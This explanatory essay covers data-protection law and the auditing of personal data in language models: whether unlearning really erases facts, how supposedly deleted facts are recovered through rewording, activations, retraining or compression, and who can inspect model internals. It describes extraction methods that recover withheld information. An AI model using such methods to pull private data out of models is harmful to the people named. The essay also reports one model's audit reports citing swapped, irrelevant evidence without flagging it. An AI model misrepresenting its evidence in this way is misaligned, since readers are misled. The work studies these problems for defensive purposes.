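EU rules on processing personal data for AI may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI models without consent, on the basis of their legitimate interest. Companies often rely on that basis already, but its validity is disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people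 would keep a right to object, and that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. The existing law applies until Parliament and member states agree on a text.

noyb's *AI*, a September 2026 statement about a leaked draft, called the plan a "digital expropriation" that would put companies' profits above people's right to data protection. The change would weaken one ground for deletion, since a person could less easily argue that the company had no legal basis for training on their data. It would leave the dispute over weights open because, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports, member states want to keep the current definition of personal data.

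### Checking that a fact is gone

Suppose the developer agrees to erase the link between Maria Silva and Scrabble. It can filter the model's output, edit the weights, or use unlearning, which is further training to remove particular information. The EDPB points out that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing to stop someone with access to the model from extracting the information directly.

Changing the weights can also leave the fact recoverable. Nolte and colleagues used MEMIT, a model editing method related to ROME, to change GPT-J's answer for the US president's surname from Trump to Macron. The edited model answered "Macron" to the original prompt but still answered "Trump" when they reworded the question. Reworded prompts are enough to expose this kind of failure, so a company should try them before more elaborate tests.

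Other failures show up inside the model. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil and colleagues used ROME and other editing methods to delete facts from models including GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rewording the questions and by reading intermediate activations. They recovered supposedly deleted facts up to 38% of the time, counting an attempt as successful if the right answer was among a limited number of candidates. That standard makes sense for a password, because an attacker can try each candidate, but it is too lenient for someone's favourite board game, because a short list of popular games will often include the right one by chance.

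In 2024, Yihuai Hong and colleagues looked for traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge by projecting vectors from the MLP weights onto the vocabulary. They found hundreds of vectors that each encoded a recognisable subject. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Damaging the vectors directly did remove the knowledge, and made the model harder to manipulate into revealing it. This is good evidence that unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. But the subjects were common ones, and a private person is unlikely to have a vector of her own that an auditor could inspect.

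A trace of a deleted fact in a model's internals doesn't prove that anyone can still use the fact. Later layers may not use the information, or the trace may have nothing to do with the deleted data. For example, after the developer erases Maria Silva's country from the model, a decoder may still return "Brazil" because of her surname.

Stronger evidence comes from studies that got models to produce the supposedly removed facts again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The retraining hadn't supplied these answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

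Facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. Companies often compress models by rounding their weights to make the models cheaper to run. In another 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Before compression, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After heavy compression, they retained 83%. The likely reason is that unlearning changes each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to the nearest half turns both values into 0.5. A company should therefore repeat its checks on every compressed version it releases.

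To interpret such results, researchers need to compare them with results from a model that never learned the fact. They could train one copy of a model on biographies of invented people and then erase the people's favourite games from it, and train a second copy on the same biographies with the games left out. The second copy shows how often guessing succeeds. If the same recovery attempts find the right game for 10% of people in that copy and 30% in the first, the erasure has left information behind. Retraining a large model without one real person's data is usually too expensive, so a developer would have to rely on tests of the method using invented people. These tests may make erasure look more effective than it is, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned in a short final round of training are easier to erase than facts learned in the main training.

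Finding no trace is weak evidence of erasure when the tool misses most attributes. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the erasure failed, and the tool detects 18% of the attributes a model holds, which was the upper limit for the Activation Oracles on open models. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of failure only falls to about 45%:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.82}{0.5\times0.82+0.5\times1}\approx0.45$$

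Even this assumes that the tool never reports an attribute that is gone, and that an erased attribute is no harder to detect than an ordinary one. A developer can truthfully report that the attempts it lists failed to recover the fact. The EDPB likewise counts passing such tests only as evidence that a model resists the attacks they covered.

### Who can look inside

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen3 and read its activations. For most leading commercial models, only the developer has this access, so an outside auditor needs an invitation or a legal order.

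Developers have begun to invite outside evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from the non-profit AI evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

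These agreements bring interpretability specialists from Transluce and Goodfire into a company that has the models, but whether they can run their own tools on activations depends on the agreed scope. The agreements are also meant for assessing model safety and give Maria Silva no way to request an audit of her name. Data protection authorities are better placed to help her. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand the information they need for an investigation, and a company that can't support its claim that a model is anonymous risks a finding that it breached its duty of accountability.

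An auditor could test a developer's tool without seeing the model's weights. The auditor would write biographies of invented people, and the developer would train a copy of the model on them. A separate team that hadn't read the biographies would then run the tool and return the list of attributes it produced, which the auditor could score for completeness and precision. Someone would have to make sure that this team and the one that trained the model didn't share information.

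### Reporting internal evidence

Access alone doesn't make a report reliable. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For each passage, the instructions stayed the same but the supporting evidence varied. Some reports used a summary and selected quotations from the passage. Others used records of another model's internals, including autoencoder features and logit lens readings. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

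| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and quotations | 3.9 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 10.1 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |

Internal evidence more than doubled the number of citations but made the claims less grounded in the text. The report writer cited 93% of the autoencoder features, which come with readable labels, but only 3% of the records of what happened when researchers changed the model's activations. This preference is wrong for an audit of associations, because an intervention can show that a feature affects the output, whereas a label is only a guess at what the feature means.

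Yoo then gave the report writer internal evidence from a different passage without disclosing the swap. In 39 of 60 cases, reviewers rated the report as largely correct but found that it seriously misused evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The correct conclusions came from the original passage, and the irrelevant citations made them look better supported than they were.

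The experiment used small models, and its task didn't require internal evidence because the answers were in the passage. Internal evidence could be more useful in an audit of associations, which has no such text. The same control would still work well. If an auditor receives activations from another person's name and still reports pizza for Maria Silva, that answer came from something other than the activations for her name.

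In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose common guidelines for checking interpretability results. They say researchers should support a probe result with a causal test, check that a patching result holds across several sets of prompts, and report how often an autoencoder feature fails to activate when it should. Researchers should also run every method on a baseline that should produce no finding. Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields, including the minimum reporting rules that biologists use for gene expression experiments. They want researchers to keep reviewing results after publication and to record which earlier claims each conclusion depends on, so that others can trace the effects of an error.

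These proposals and the lawyer's advice fit together. The table shows what a report could record for one attribute, with illustrative results.

| Item | Entry for (Maria Silva, favourite food, pizza) |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, tested on 3 December 2026 |
| Input | "My name is Maria Silva" and four other texts without food in them |
| Tool | Verbalizer built from a version of the model that had not seen her biographies |
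| Stability | "Pizza" in 41 of 50 answers |
| Invented names | "Pizza" in 6 of 50 answers |
| Name as text, no activations | "Pizza" in 5 of 50 answers |
| Causal test | Noise in her name lowers the probability of "pizza" from 30% to 10% |
| Prompting | "Pizza" ranks first in 8 of 11 wordings |

The last row shows whether the internal evidence added anything. Here it provided a second kind of support for one attribute on the list but added no new ones. Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and a table like this could do the same if the auditor tried 20 tools and reported only the one that worked. The report should therefore list the failed attempts too.

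### How others could use the same tools

A tool that lists what a model associates with Maria Silva works equally well for an employer or a stalker. White-box methods increase the risk of misuse because they can sometimes recover information that a developer has trained a model to withhold, and output filters offer no protection once someone has the weights.

Inaccurate tools can also do harm. An employer who sees "murder" on a list for Holmen may not ask whether the association is in the model or is the verbalizer's error. Inferences from a name can also be intrusive, and readers can mistake a guess about someone's sexual orientation for a finding when it appears in a table of confidence scores.

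Even a person auditing their own name discloses personal information. LMP2 sends the name and the first two letters of each true value to the company that runs the model, and Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that it doesn't protect people from that company. Erasure checks have a similar problem, because someone has to keep a record of the fact to test whether it is gone from the model. In Holmen's case, someone would have to keep the murder accusation on file with his name.

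Developers can reduce the risk by running the audit themselves, checking the requester's identity and sending the results only to the person concerned. They can keep the erasure record separate from other systems and delete it after a fixed number of checks. Researchers can test their tools on invented people and publish only aggregate results for real people. These steps don't stop someone from running a published tool on a downloaded model. A developer should therefore audit for private people's data before releasing the weights, while it can still remove that data from the training set and retrain.
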